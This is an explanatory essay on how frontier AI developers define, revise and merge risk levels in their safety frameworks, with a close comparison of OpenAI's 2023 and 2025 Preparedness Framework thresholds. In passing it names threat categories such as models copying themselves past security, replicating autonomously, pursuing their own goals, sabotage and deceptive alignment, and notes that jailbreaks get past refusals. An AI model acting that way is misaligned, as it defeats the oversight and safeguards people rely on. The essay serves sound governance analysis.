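# Removing and redrawing risk levels in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

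## What is a risk level in an AI developer's safety framework?

A safety framework is a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities an AI developer tests its models for, and what the developer must do when a model has one. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Some other signatories have not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, according to METR's index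 of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

A risk level is a named band of capability or risk to which a developer can assign a model. A capability threshold is the written description of a capability that marks the lower edge of a level. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. Microsoft's framework has four levels, from low to critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a model at the low level provides no information that is not already public. At medium, it gives some help to an expert with a doctorate who is working on a known weapon. At high, it gives that expert meaningful help with a novel weapon, or gives someone with an ordinary science education meaningful help with a known one. At critical, it gives the expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel weapon, or gives someone with little skill meaningful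 help with a known one.

Other developers define their levels differently. OpenAI has had two levels since 2025, High and Critical. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the points at which a model could lead to severe harm without added protections, and in April 2026 it added a lower set called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) grade protections rather than models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures, and separate capability thresholds determine which set a model needs.

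### One model, step by step

Suppose a developer has nearly finished training a new model, an imaginary one called Heron, and follows the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Long before Heron exists, the developer first needs a threat model, a plausible causal path from something an AI system can do to a catastrophe. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm meets five criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI (for example, with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met the criteria in 2025. In biology, one path that worries OpenAI starts with a person who has only basic technical training and ends with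 an attack using a known agent.

The developer then turns the threat model into thresholds. A model reaches High in biology if it gives such a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 could have given, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without a human once connected to laboratory equipment.

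Nobody can test Heron against those sentences directly, because that would mean giving a novice the model and a laboratory and waiting to see whether they made a weapon, so the developer uses substitute tests. OpenAI calls the automated ones "scalable evaluations" and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the level. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a real model, includes a biology test of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. A group of 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on it, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores.

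OpenAI assumes that a lack of hands-on laboratory knowledge is one of the main things preventing a novice from making a weapon, and that written troubleshooting questions measure that knowledge. Both assumptions are reasonable, and OpenAI presents the first as a hypothesis. But a model can score higher than most virologists on an exam and still be unable to get a beginner through a month of failed cell cultures.

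The developer also has to test Heron under conditions that bring out its best performance. OpenAI tests at the highest system settings, with the best available supporting software, and on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a way to get better performance from the same model.

If Heron passes the indicative threshold on three of four biology tests, the results go into a report for an internal committee, which at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group. The committee can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold for the risk level, or ask for deeper study, such as work with outside experts or a trial in a real laboratory. The scores inform this decision but do not determine it, and OpenAI refers to "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The company's leadership can accept or reject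 the committee's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

If the answer is yes, Heron is designated High in biology. Each model gets a separate designation for each area, with no overall grade. For example, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

The designation then triggers safeguards. If a model is rated High in biology, the developer must protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Before outside release, the developer must also have defences against misuse, such as refusals that hold up under attack, monitoring of users, or access only for people it trusts. A Critical rating requires safeguards while the model is still in development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would suffice for a Critical model, and it committed to halting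 further development of any such model until it had.

### Capability and remaining risk

Heron's High rating describes what the model could do with its safeguards off. The danger that remains with them on is the subject of a separate report and a separate decision. Two models with the same rating can carry very different risks if one has tested safeguards and anyone can download and alter the other.

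From the start, OpenAI distinguished between a model's risk before and after safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the level of "pre-mitigation" risk, meaning risk before safeguards, determined the security measures. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly identifies the capability levels at which models would pose heightened risk without additional mitigations. The clearest example is OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced both that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability and that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. These statements are compatible because the first describes the model without safeguards and the second describes the model customers would use.

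The term "risk level" blurs the difference between a model's capabilities and the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, and so do some of the documents. Microsoft, for example, rates a *capability* as low, medium, high or critical *risk*. In most frameworks, the named levels are really capability levels. OpenAI doesn't grade the remaining risk and only judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic has moved somewhat towards assessing risk itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the company's older policy as attaching required safeguards to defined capability levels. The February 2026 version centres on reports that estimate risk across all the models Anthropic has deployed.

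### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling a capability out means showing that a model lacks it, and ruling it in means showing that the model has it. These require different evidence, and there can be a long period when neither has been shown.

It used to be easy to rule out that a model had reached a given risk level, because a model that cannot answer questions an ordinary expert gets right is unlikely to coach a novice through the same work. In April 2025, OpenAI could still write that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. This argument fails once a model outperforms the experts, and no other argument automatically replaces it, because a high score on a proxy test does not prove that the model has the dangerous capability.

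It can be unclear whether a model has reached a risk level, as Astra's biology results show. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated, meaning that scores are now too high for the tests to measure much. One of the two is a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly, but its score was 90% because OpenAI counts every refusal as correct, to avoid underestimating a model that has learned to decline such questions. On the fourth test, Astra scored 45% even with refusals counted as correct, below the 54% threshold. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, and added that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

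A developer makes a precautionary designation when it assigns the higher level because it cannot rule the capability out, even without proof that the model has it. If Heron's developer rates the model too high, it pays for unnecessary safeguards and Heron wrongly refuses some biologists. If it rates Heron too low and the threat model is right, thousands of people die. Because the second error is so much worse, a fairly modest probability that Heron has the capability is enough to justify the higher rating.

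Dangerous capabilities are easier to confirm in cybersecurity than in biology, because a developer can let a model attack real software in a sealed environment. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported only that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and OpenAI tightened its controls on that basis. By 1 September, it had confirmed the capability, after Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. Developers have no equally safe way to observe a biological attack from start to finish, so a precautionary rating in biology may stay precautionary for years.

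A developer in doubt can also keep the lower designation and still do some of the work that the higher one requires. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the risks of the model pursuing its own goals, but Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

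### Designation inflation

Repeated precaution across releases has a side effect called designation inflation, in which designations drift toward the elevated levels until readers can learn little about any one model from its label. This can happen even when the developer acts in good faith. Models improve while the thresholds stay fixed, and a doubt that the developer could not resolve for one model will usually be harder to resolve for its successor. Costs also favor elevated designations. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse many existing ones. This is sensible, but it makes the second precautionary High designation much cheaper than the first and gives the developer little reason to fund a long laboratory study whose best outcome is a lower rating.

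Suppose Heron's developer releases twenty models over two years and rates nineteen of them High in biology. Even if all nineteen ratings are correct, someone who reads that the latest model is High learns almost nothing, because they would have guessed that anyway. They cannot tell whether the model is slightly more capable than the first of the nineteen or just short of Critical. A regulator with a handful of biosecurity specialists has the same problem when deciding which models the specialists should examine first. It could compare the underlying test scores, but developers retire tests as models saturate them, so the scores may not be comparable across releases either.

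The effect on the developer's own staff is probably the least visible. When every model gets the same rating, staff stop treating the rating as a decision. They apply the usual safeguards and have less occasion to ask whether the new model differs from the last.

A High rating still triggers safeguards even if every model has it, and a developer that wants nothing more from its levels could reasonably be content. OpenAI gave a similar reason for dropping Low and Medium, saying that the two levels had played no operational part in its work. But inflation leaves the levels unable to separate models that differ in how dangerous they are. It is harder to tell whether the revisions of the past three years have restored any of that ability than whether they changed the levels' names.

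The table below gives the main revisions at the three developers. Anthropic keeps a list of its policy's versions up to May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the July version. Google DeepMind (2025) outlined the third version of its framework in a post that it later extended to cover the fourth, and the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* gives dates for all four. OpenAI has issued two editions of its Preparedness Framework and a *Frontier Governance Framework*, and it announced further changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

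| Date | Developer | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta), with levels from Low to Critical |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.0, with CCLs |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Version 2.0 ties Capability Thresholds to Required Safeguards |
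| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Version 2.0 adds deceptive alignment |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Version 2.1 adds a CBRN threshold and splits the one for AI research |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Version 2 removes Low and Medium |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Version 2.2 narrows the scope of ASL-3 security |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 sharpens the CCL definitions |
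| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.0 rewrites the policy and introduces Risk Reports |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Version 3.1 adds TCLs |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.3 revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, with its own risk tiers |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.4 |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Announcement that the Preparedness Framework will change |

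## How can one tell whether a changed set of levels informs better?

A revision can merge two levels, split one in two, add a level where there was none, move the threshold between two levels, or keep the levels and change what the developer must do when a model reaches one. OpenAI's removal of Low and Medium was a merger, because every model that would have had either label now counts as below High. A developer can present any of these five changes as a clarification. Checking that claim requires a measure of discrimination, meaning how well a set of levels separates models that differ in how dangerous they are.

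### Entropy and mutual information

Take an invented developer that has rated twelve models for help with biological weapons: two Low, six Medium and four High. Someone who is about to learn the rating of one of them, picked at random, is in some doubt, and the label removes the doubt. Information theory measures the amount in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a share *p* of the models carry a label, learning that a model has it is worth log₂(1/*p*) bits. Medium, which half the models carry, is worth 1 bit. High is worth 1.58 bits and Low 2.58. Rare labels tell a reader more but turn up less often, so one weights each by its share and adds them up. The result is the entropy of the labels, the average information in one label:

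(1/6 × 2.58) + (1/2 × 1) + (1/3 × 1.58) = 1.46 bits

Three levels can carry at most 1.58 bits, with four models in each, so this developer is using its scale almost fully.

Entropy only measures how varied the labels are. A developer that rated its models by rolling a die would score well. What a reader wants is the mutual information between label and capability, which is how much the label tells about what the model can really do. One gets it by subtracting the noise:

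I(C; L) = H(L) − H(L | C)

Here H(L) is the entropy of the labels, and H(L | C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who already knows the model's true capability. The mutual information equals the entropy if assessors always assign the correct level, and is zero if they assign levels at random. Anyone can calculate the entropy by counting published labels, but it is only an upper bound on the mutual information. Calculating the mutual information itself requires independent knowledge of what the models can do.

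### What each change can do

Suppose the invented developer merges Low and Medium. It now has eight models below High and four at High, and the entropy falls from 1.46 bits to 0.92. No merger can raise the mutual information, however poor the assessors are. Anyone can work out the new label from the old one without looking at the model, so the new label cannot contain any information about the model that the old one lacked. At best, a merger leaves the mutual information unchanged, which happens when the assessors could not tell the two levels apart. Mergers make assessors agree more often, because there is one fewer boundary to disagree about, and a developer might mistake that agreement for accuracy. The assessors might also use the time they save to test more carefully for High, which would improve the ratings, but the improvement would come from the extra testing rather than the merger.

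A few years later the same developer rates another twelve models, one as Medium and eleven as High. These labels carry 0.41 bits. No model is rated Low, so deleting that level changes nothing. The labels had already become less informative because nearly all the models were rated High.

The developer then splits High into a lower half with six models and an upper half with five, which raises the entropy to 1.33 bits. Whether readers learn more from the split depends on how the assessors sorted the models. In the table, "capability" means the level where a model truly belongs.

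| The later twelve models (invented) | Entropy of the labels | Information about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Medium 1, High 11 | 0.41 bits | 0.41 bits |
| High split 6 and 5, every model sorted correctly | 1.33 bits | 1.33 bits |
| High split 6 and 5, one model from each half on the wrong side | 1.33 bits | 0.70 bits |
| High split 6 and 5 at random | 1.33 bits | 0.41 bits |
| High threshold raised: Medium 7, High 5 | 0.98 bits | 0.98 bits |

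The random split leaves readers exactly as well informed as before, although the published labels look just as varied as those of the perfect one. The row with two mistakes is more sobering. Assessors who place nine of the eleven models correctly recover less than a third of what the split could have added. (With so few models, even a random split will usually look slightly informative by luck, so a small gain in a real set of ratings means little.)

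Assessors can always split High ratings into confirmed and precautionary, because they know which kind each one is. They could put this in the label, which would inform readers about the state of the evidence, and about capability too if the confirmed models tend to be stronger.

Adding a level splits the range it falls in. A new top level adds no information until a model reaches it. A new bottom level, like Google's TCLs, divides models that were previously grouped together only because they had not reached the first threshold. It informs readers only while there are models on both sides of it.

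Moving a threshold can raise or lower the information the labels carry, depending on where the models fall. In the last row of the table, the developer has raised the threshold for High so that the six weaker models drop back to Medium. The labels now carry more than twice as much information as before, with no new level added. But those six models have lost the safeguards that High requires, though they are no less dangerous. A revision can therefore distinguish models better by reducing protection, and a measure in bits doesn't capture that loss.

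If the developer changes only what a level requires, the labels are as informative about capability as before, although the remaining risk may differ. The change may still affect the labels indirectly, because a High rating that requires less of the developer is easier to give, and the assessors may give it on weaker evidence.

### Checking a split against something outside it

Some other fields have been able to test whether splitting a level was informative. The Swiss avalanche service publishes its forecasts on a five-level danger scale. From the winter of 2016/17, its forecasters also recorded, but did not publish, whether they expected conditions to be low, in the middle or high within the level. Nobody had defined these sub-levels. *On the correlation between a sub-level qualifier refining the danger level* (Techel, Mayer and colleagues, 2022) compared five winters of sub-level records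 with avalanche reports, stability tests in the snow, accidents relative to the number of people on ski tours, and two computer models that the forecasters had not used. The measure of danger rose from one sub-level to the next in 69 of 74 comparisons and fell in two. The forecasters could therefore tell the parts of a level apart, though there was little data for the two highest levels.

The forecasters could not make finer distinctions everywhere. The service did not split the lowest level because any further distinction within it seemed impossible. For wet snow, designation inflation appeared within the split levels during a single test winter. Forecasters mostly chose "high within the level", and the service stopped using the sub-levels for wet snow after that winter.

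The forecasters judged in two steps, first choosing a level by its definition and then placing the day relative to other days at that level. Techel and colleagues explain that people can make finer distinctions by comparing things than by rating them on an absolute scale with many points. An AI developer could probably use the same method by asking whether a new model helps a novice more than the last model rated High did. This is easier than asking whether the new model meets the written description of a new level, because the developer still has the old model and can run both on the same tasks.

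Moody's once refined its bond-rating classes for all bonds at once, without warning, when nothing had changed about the borrowers. In *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, Kliger and Sarig (2000) found that when a company's finer rating was better than expected, its debt rose in value and its shares fell. When the rating was worse than expected, the reverse happened. Investors would have had little reason to react to a split they thought was arbitrary, so the finer ratings probably gave them new information. Because the same bonds had an old and a new rating on the same day, no change in the bonds could explain the difference. Comparing 2024 models under old risk levels with 2026 models under new ones mixes up changes in the levels with changes in the models. A developer could avoid this by re-rating its last ten models whenever it revises its levels.

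A changed set of levels would still need something to check its ratings against, and biological weapons risk has no equivalent of an avalanche count or a market price. The nearest substitute is a trial in which novices do real laboratory work with a model's help. Anthropic supported an extensive one and reported in February 2026 that the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had also found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In some cases a model had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not say whether it had passed. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to fix rating inflation by splitting the High level, because assessors who cannot tell whether a model has passed one threshold will mostly be guessing about a second one close to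 it.

### Where inflation can go

A revision can also move inflation elsewhere without removing it. It could move to four obvious places, and an outsider could look for a sign of each, though none of these signs is proof.

| Where the inflation goes | What an outsider would see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Into the next level up | The higher level fills with precautionary ratings that no later study settles | The models have reached that level, and confirmations will follow |
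| Inside one wide level | Nearly every model has the same label, although scores on an unchanged test differ widely | The test measures differences that do not affect the danger |
| Below a raised threshold | A new model stays below the line with results that would have put an earlier model above it | The developer has learned that the old line was too low |
| Into weaker consequences | The same label requires less than it did in the previous edition | Other safeguards now do the same work |

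OpenAI was unable to rule out a Critical capability in Astra, and within weeks it confirmed the capability. This is an example of the innocent explanation in the top row.

Finding a raised threshold requires comparing two versions of a framework. Zhu (2026) did this for seven developers in *Silent Revision*, tracing commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research originally covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The third version of the framework requires that the model has been used this way, drops the 2x example, and makes the comparison with "historical rates". Google described its definitions as sharpened. Because 2x was only an example, removing it doesn't necessarily raise the threshold, but outsiders no longer have a number to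 compare a model against. Dropping "can" more clearly loosens the framework, since a model could now have the ability for some time before it meets the threshold. xAI likewise replaced a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below one in two on the MASK test, with a general statement about acceptable risk.

In the second version of Meta's framework, the High level kept its name but its consequence changed from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". Meta stated the change in its change log. Zhu classes it as a weakening with some strengthening mixed in, because the new version also requires strong evidence that the safeguards hold up under attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

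Zhu found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers' announcements are a poor guide to these changes. Where a developer had published some account of a revision, the account omitted 18% of the changes to triggers and thresholds and covered another 42% only in general terms, without saying what had changed or in which direction. Language models did much of the classifying, and no second person checked it independently. The total also includes commitments about governance and security, so it shows that developers loosen their frameworks more often than they tighten them, but not that three-quarters of changes to *levels* are loosenings.

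Comparing the consequences of each level can also mislead, because the same word may measure different things in the old and new frameworks. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with safeguards, after previously saying that it would release nothing above "medium risk". This is not the straightforward weakening it sounds like, because the old limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards, while the new High level describes its capability before them.

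The safeguards required at a given level can change even between editions of a framework. Under a clause on marginal risk in its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. If OpenAI used the clause, a High model released afterwards could have weaker protection than one released before, even though the level's name and definition had not changed.

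### Levels as triggers

All of this treats levels as a scale for ranking models, and a developer could fairly reply that it never meant them as one. Anthropic describes the safeguards attached to its original levels as if-then commitments. It hoped these would act as a "forcing function" by making its staff treat the safeguards as requirements for a launch, and it credits them with better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests. When OpenAI cut its levels to two, it likewise said that the remaining thresholds "map to specific operational commitments". Levels used this way, like a smoke alarm, have to trigger a response at the right moment, and finer gradations would not improve that response.

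Information is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. If the invented developer applies the same safeguards to Low and Medium models, merging the two levels gives its readers 0.54 fewer bits of information but changes none of its launches. Mutual information also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does. Under those rules, rating a Low model Medium does no harm, while rating a High model Medium could be a disaster. A two-level set that is nearly always right about which models are High is better for safety than a five-level set that is right about every level except High.

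The argument covers the developer's decision to launch, but not a regulator's choice of which High models to examine first. Before launch, the developer must also decide when to start building the next set of safeguards. OpenAI commits to begin that work once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, so it needs some idea of how far away the threshold is. It can estimate this from its internal test scores, and the Medium level used to give the public a rough indication too.

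A level's value as a trigger also depends on the safeguards it triggers. A developer can remove the Medium level and still protect people from a High model exactly as before. But if the developer weakens the requirements for High, reaching that level will still trigger safeguards, and those safeguards will protect people less. Someone who defends levels as triggers therefore has little reason to object to losing the lower ones, but strong reason to read the requirements for High word by word in each new edition of the framework.

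## What did OpenAI change when it dropped Low and Medium in 2025?

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 and labelled it a beta. It covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, survive and do AI research without people directing it. For each area, OpenAI described four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In CBRN, a Low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, while a Medium model gave meaningful help to experts who wanted to make a known weapon. OpenAI called its descriptions from Medium upward "speculative" and expected to refine them as research came in.

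OpenAI gave each model two ratings per area and recorded them on a scorecard. The pre-mitigation rating described the model without safeguards, including versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further) for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation rating came from running the same tests with safeguards on. OpenAI illustrated the scorecard with invented results for an imaginary model. The model rated Low in cybersecurity and CBRN both with and without safeguards, while safeguards lowered its persuasion and autonomy ratings from Medium to Low. Without safeguards it could write something as persuasive as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, and with them only something like a low-quality article. A fifth row, "unknown unknowns", stood for dangers that nobody had identified yet.

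A model that rated High or Critical before safeguards needed security designed to prevent theft. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or below, and would develop it further only if that rating was High or below. In one of the beta's example scenarios, a newly trained model rates High in persuasion. OpenAI's teams add safeguards, repeat the tests, find that the model now rates Medium, and approve it for release after an outside audit. So even in 2023, OpenAI planned to release models with High capabilities if safeguards lowered their rating to Medium or below.

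### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI removed Low and Medium in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the change as streamlining to "two clear thresholds". The framework's change log gives the only specific reason, that the two levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work".

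The change log seems right, even though it appears to contradict the beta's rule that OpenAI could deploy only models rated Medium or below. Those are the same models as the ones rated below High, so OpenAI preserved the boundary for deployment by keeping the High threshold. It deleted only the boundary between Low and Medium. None of the beta's three rules depended on that boundary, and a model could move from Low to Medium without OpenAI having to add any safeguards.

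OpenAI's case for dropping Medium is less convincing when it comes to the level's written definition, which, because of the deployment rule, was also a public limit on how dangerous a finished product could be. Under that limit, a product could help an expert make a known chemical weapon, but it could not enable someone with an introductory biology course to make one. Readers might have thought the limit too loose, but they could see where it was. In version 2, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and no level describes how much danger may remain. OpenAI does not mention this loss in the change log.

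OpenAI had a good reason to stop measuring remaining risk in the old way, which was to rerun capability tests on a model with its safeguards on. The change log calls this a "flawed approach". A model that refuses almost every plain request for help with a pathogen will score low on such a test, even if anyone who knows a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) can still get all the help they want. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a review on the forum LessWrong, makes the same criticism and calls the old approach "deeply confused". Under version 2, OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen, matches safeguards to each, and measures how well each safeguard works, for example by how much effort testers need to break it. This is a better test, but OpenAI could have adopted it and still kept a description of the result it was aiming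 for.

OpenAI also wrote in the beta that monitoring gradations of risk would help it "get in front of escalating threats", a purpose for the lower levels that none of the beta's rules reflected. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends Low and Medium on similar grounds in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). He concedes that they may have been "non-functional", since everyone had agreed that Medium models were fine to release and every decent model would by then be at least Medium, but he argues that they helped people think. With four levels, he could score a model from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical) and ask OpenAI whether it agreed. He guessed that GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, scored 2.1 in cybersecurity, 1.7 in CBRN (with a question mark), 1.5 in persuasion, 1.8 in autonomy and 2.2 for unknown unknowns, all of which would be "below High" under version 2.

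Readers lost little if nearly every new model would have been Medium anyway, as Mowshowitz's own concession suggests. They lost more in any area where models were still moving from Low to Medium. Mowshowitz's decimals suggest more precision than anyone had, and he doesn't claim that precision. Still, someone who disagreed with his 1.7 could explain why, which isn't possible when a model is described only as below High.

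Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a harsher criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They argue that by deleting Medium, OpenAI "encourages" the deployment of models with Medium capabilities for severe harm. They point out that OpenAI had released its model o1 after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion, but the beta's rules expressly permitted that release. Deleting the label gave OpenAI no new permission, but it made the existing permission harder to see, because a system card no longer has to say that the company is releasing a model with Medium capabilities.

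### High and Critical in the two versions

OpenAI also rewrote the two levels it kept. The table shortens the definitions. "Rose" means that a model now has to be more capable to reach the level. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Area and level | December 2023 | April 2025 | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | An expert can develop a novel threat, OR anyone with basic training can create a CBRN threat | A novice with a basic technical background can create a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Rose |
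| Biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, OR anyone at all can create a known CBRN threat, OR the model, connected to equipment, can make a regulated or novel CBRN threat without human intervention | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, OR the model, connected to equipment, can make a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | Rose |
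| Cybersecurity, High | The model finds high-value flaws in hardened targets and develops proof-of-concept attacks unaided, OR carries out a whole operation unaided when given a detailed strategy | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets OR automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Probably fell |
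| Cybersecurity, Critical | The model develops working zero-day attacks of all severity levels across all software projects, OR devises and executes novel attack strategies given only a broad goal | The model develops working zero-day attacks of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, OR devises and executes novel attack strategies given only a broad goal | Fell |
| Self-improvement, High | The model completes open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Unclear |
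| Self-improvement, Critical | The model can survive and replicate profitably in the wild, OR copy itself out past current security, OR do AI research fully autonomously | The model is a superhuman research scientist, OR produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Rose |

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI dropped one clause and moved another down a level. The dropped clause made a model High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat, even a weak one. OpenAI included it in 2023 because it considered a weak novel threat "a leading indicator" of catastrophic ones. Under version 2, a model with that ability but no more dangerous one is below High and needs no special safeguards.

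In 2023, a model that enabled anyone, even someone with no training, to create a known weapon was Critical. Under version 2 it is High, because that level covers models that enable novices with a basic technical background to do so, and a model that can help anyone can also help them. OpenAI may release a High model once it has suitable safeguards, whereas a Critical rating would have halted the model's development.

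Both changes follow from a principle that OpenAI states in version 2. High now covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that open a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". Helping untrained people create a known pathogen is High because it makes an existing danger much more common. Helping an expert create a novel but weak agent fits neither level. The principle ranks new dangers above wider access to existing ones, but it isn't obvious that one expert with a new pathogen is more dangerous than a hundred thousand amateurs with an old one.

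OpenAI also made some smaller changes. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the category and limited the clause about a model working without human intervention to biological threats. It also fixed the baseline for comparison at the tools available in 2021. This keeps the threshold from rising over time, since a new model might otherwise look harmless because last year's model gave nearly as much help. Mowshowitz writes that the biological and chemical thresholds "have been strengthened" and make more sense. They are clearer, but only the 2021 baseline makes either of them easier to reach.

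In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved the boundaries the other way, making Critical easier to reach. In 2023, a model met the zero-day clause for Critical only if it could break "all software projects", which could never be shown because nobody can test all software. Version 2 requires "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI applied this wording when it designated Astra as its first Critical model in September 2026. Under the old wording, Astra could have qualified only through the other clause, on novel attack strategies, which OpenAI barely changed.

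OpenAI made the High cyber level easier to reach by changing the target from "hardened" to "reasonably hardened" and the flaws from "high-value" to "operationally relevant". But it also made the level harder to reach by no longer allowing for a person to give the model a detailed strategy, and by requiring the model to exploit the flaws it finds, where a proof of concept used to be enough. Mowshowitz judges the cyber thresholds "essentially unchanged". On balance, the High boundary probably fell, because the old wording was about rare and expensive attacks, such as one that takes over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

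Stein-Perlman worries that High requires a model to *automate* attacks, when models might make human hackers far more productive well before that. The beta rated a model Medium in cybersecurity if it made attackers much more efficient at key tasks, for example by saving more than half their time. Version 2 has no level for a model that makes a skilled attacker twice as fast, and OpenAI no longer has to report such a model.

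OpenAI split model autonomy into three categories. AI self-improvement kept its High and Critical levels, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without defining either level. In 2023, a model that could survive and replicate in the wild was Critical. In version 2, OpenAI's listed response to such a model is to make replication a tracked category, so it would start preparing thresholds only after a model had passed the old one. OpenAI says its threat models for replication were not mature enough. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees, citing RepliBench, a benchmark published that week, on which models were already close to replicating autonomously. OpenAI also removed the clause about a model copying itself out past the company's security, though Mowshowitz thinks the cybersecurity thresholds still cover this.

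The clause that survived, on automated AI research, became much more demanding. In 2023, OpenAI's example of Critical was a model that could find and confirm, on its own, a way to train models with half the computing power. Version 2 requires a "superhuman" research scientist, or a five-fold speed-up that lasts for several months. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator. Mowshowitz points out that if a new generation of models takes four weeks and OpenAI has to watch for three months before it can call the speed-up sustained, three more generations will have arrived by then. He expects at least four, because the new models would probably speed up the work too. He also says people have told him this test is only a backstop.

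The old and new High thresholds for self-improvement are hard to rank because they measure different things. The old one described a task the model could complete, and the new one describes the model's effect on the whole company. A model could conceivably meet the new threshold by speeding up thousands of small jobs without ever finishing an open-ended research task, or it could finish such a task and still be too slow or unreliable to help most researchers. Mowshowitz asks why the new threshold uses a 2024 baseline when the biology threshold uses 2021. He thinks that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would already have been very close to High in April 2025.

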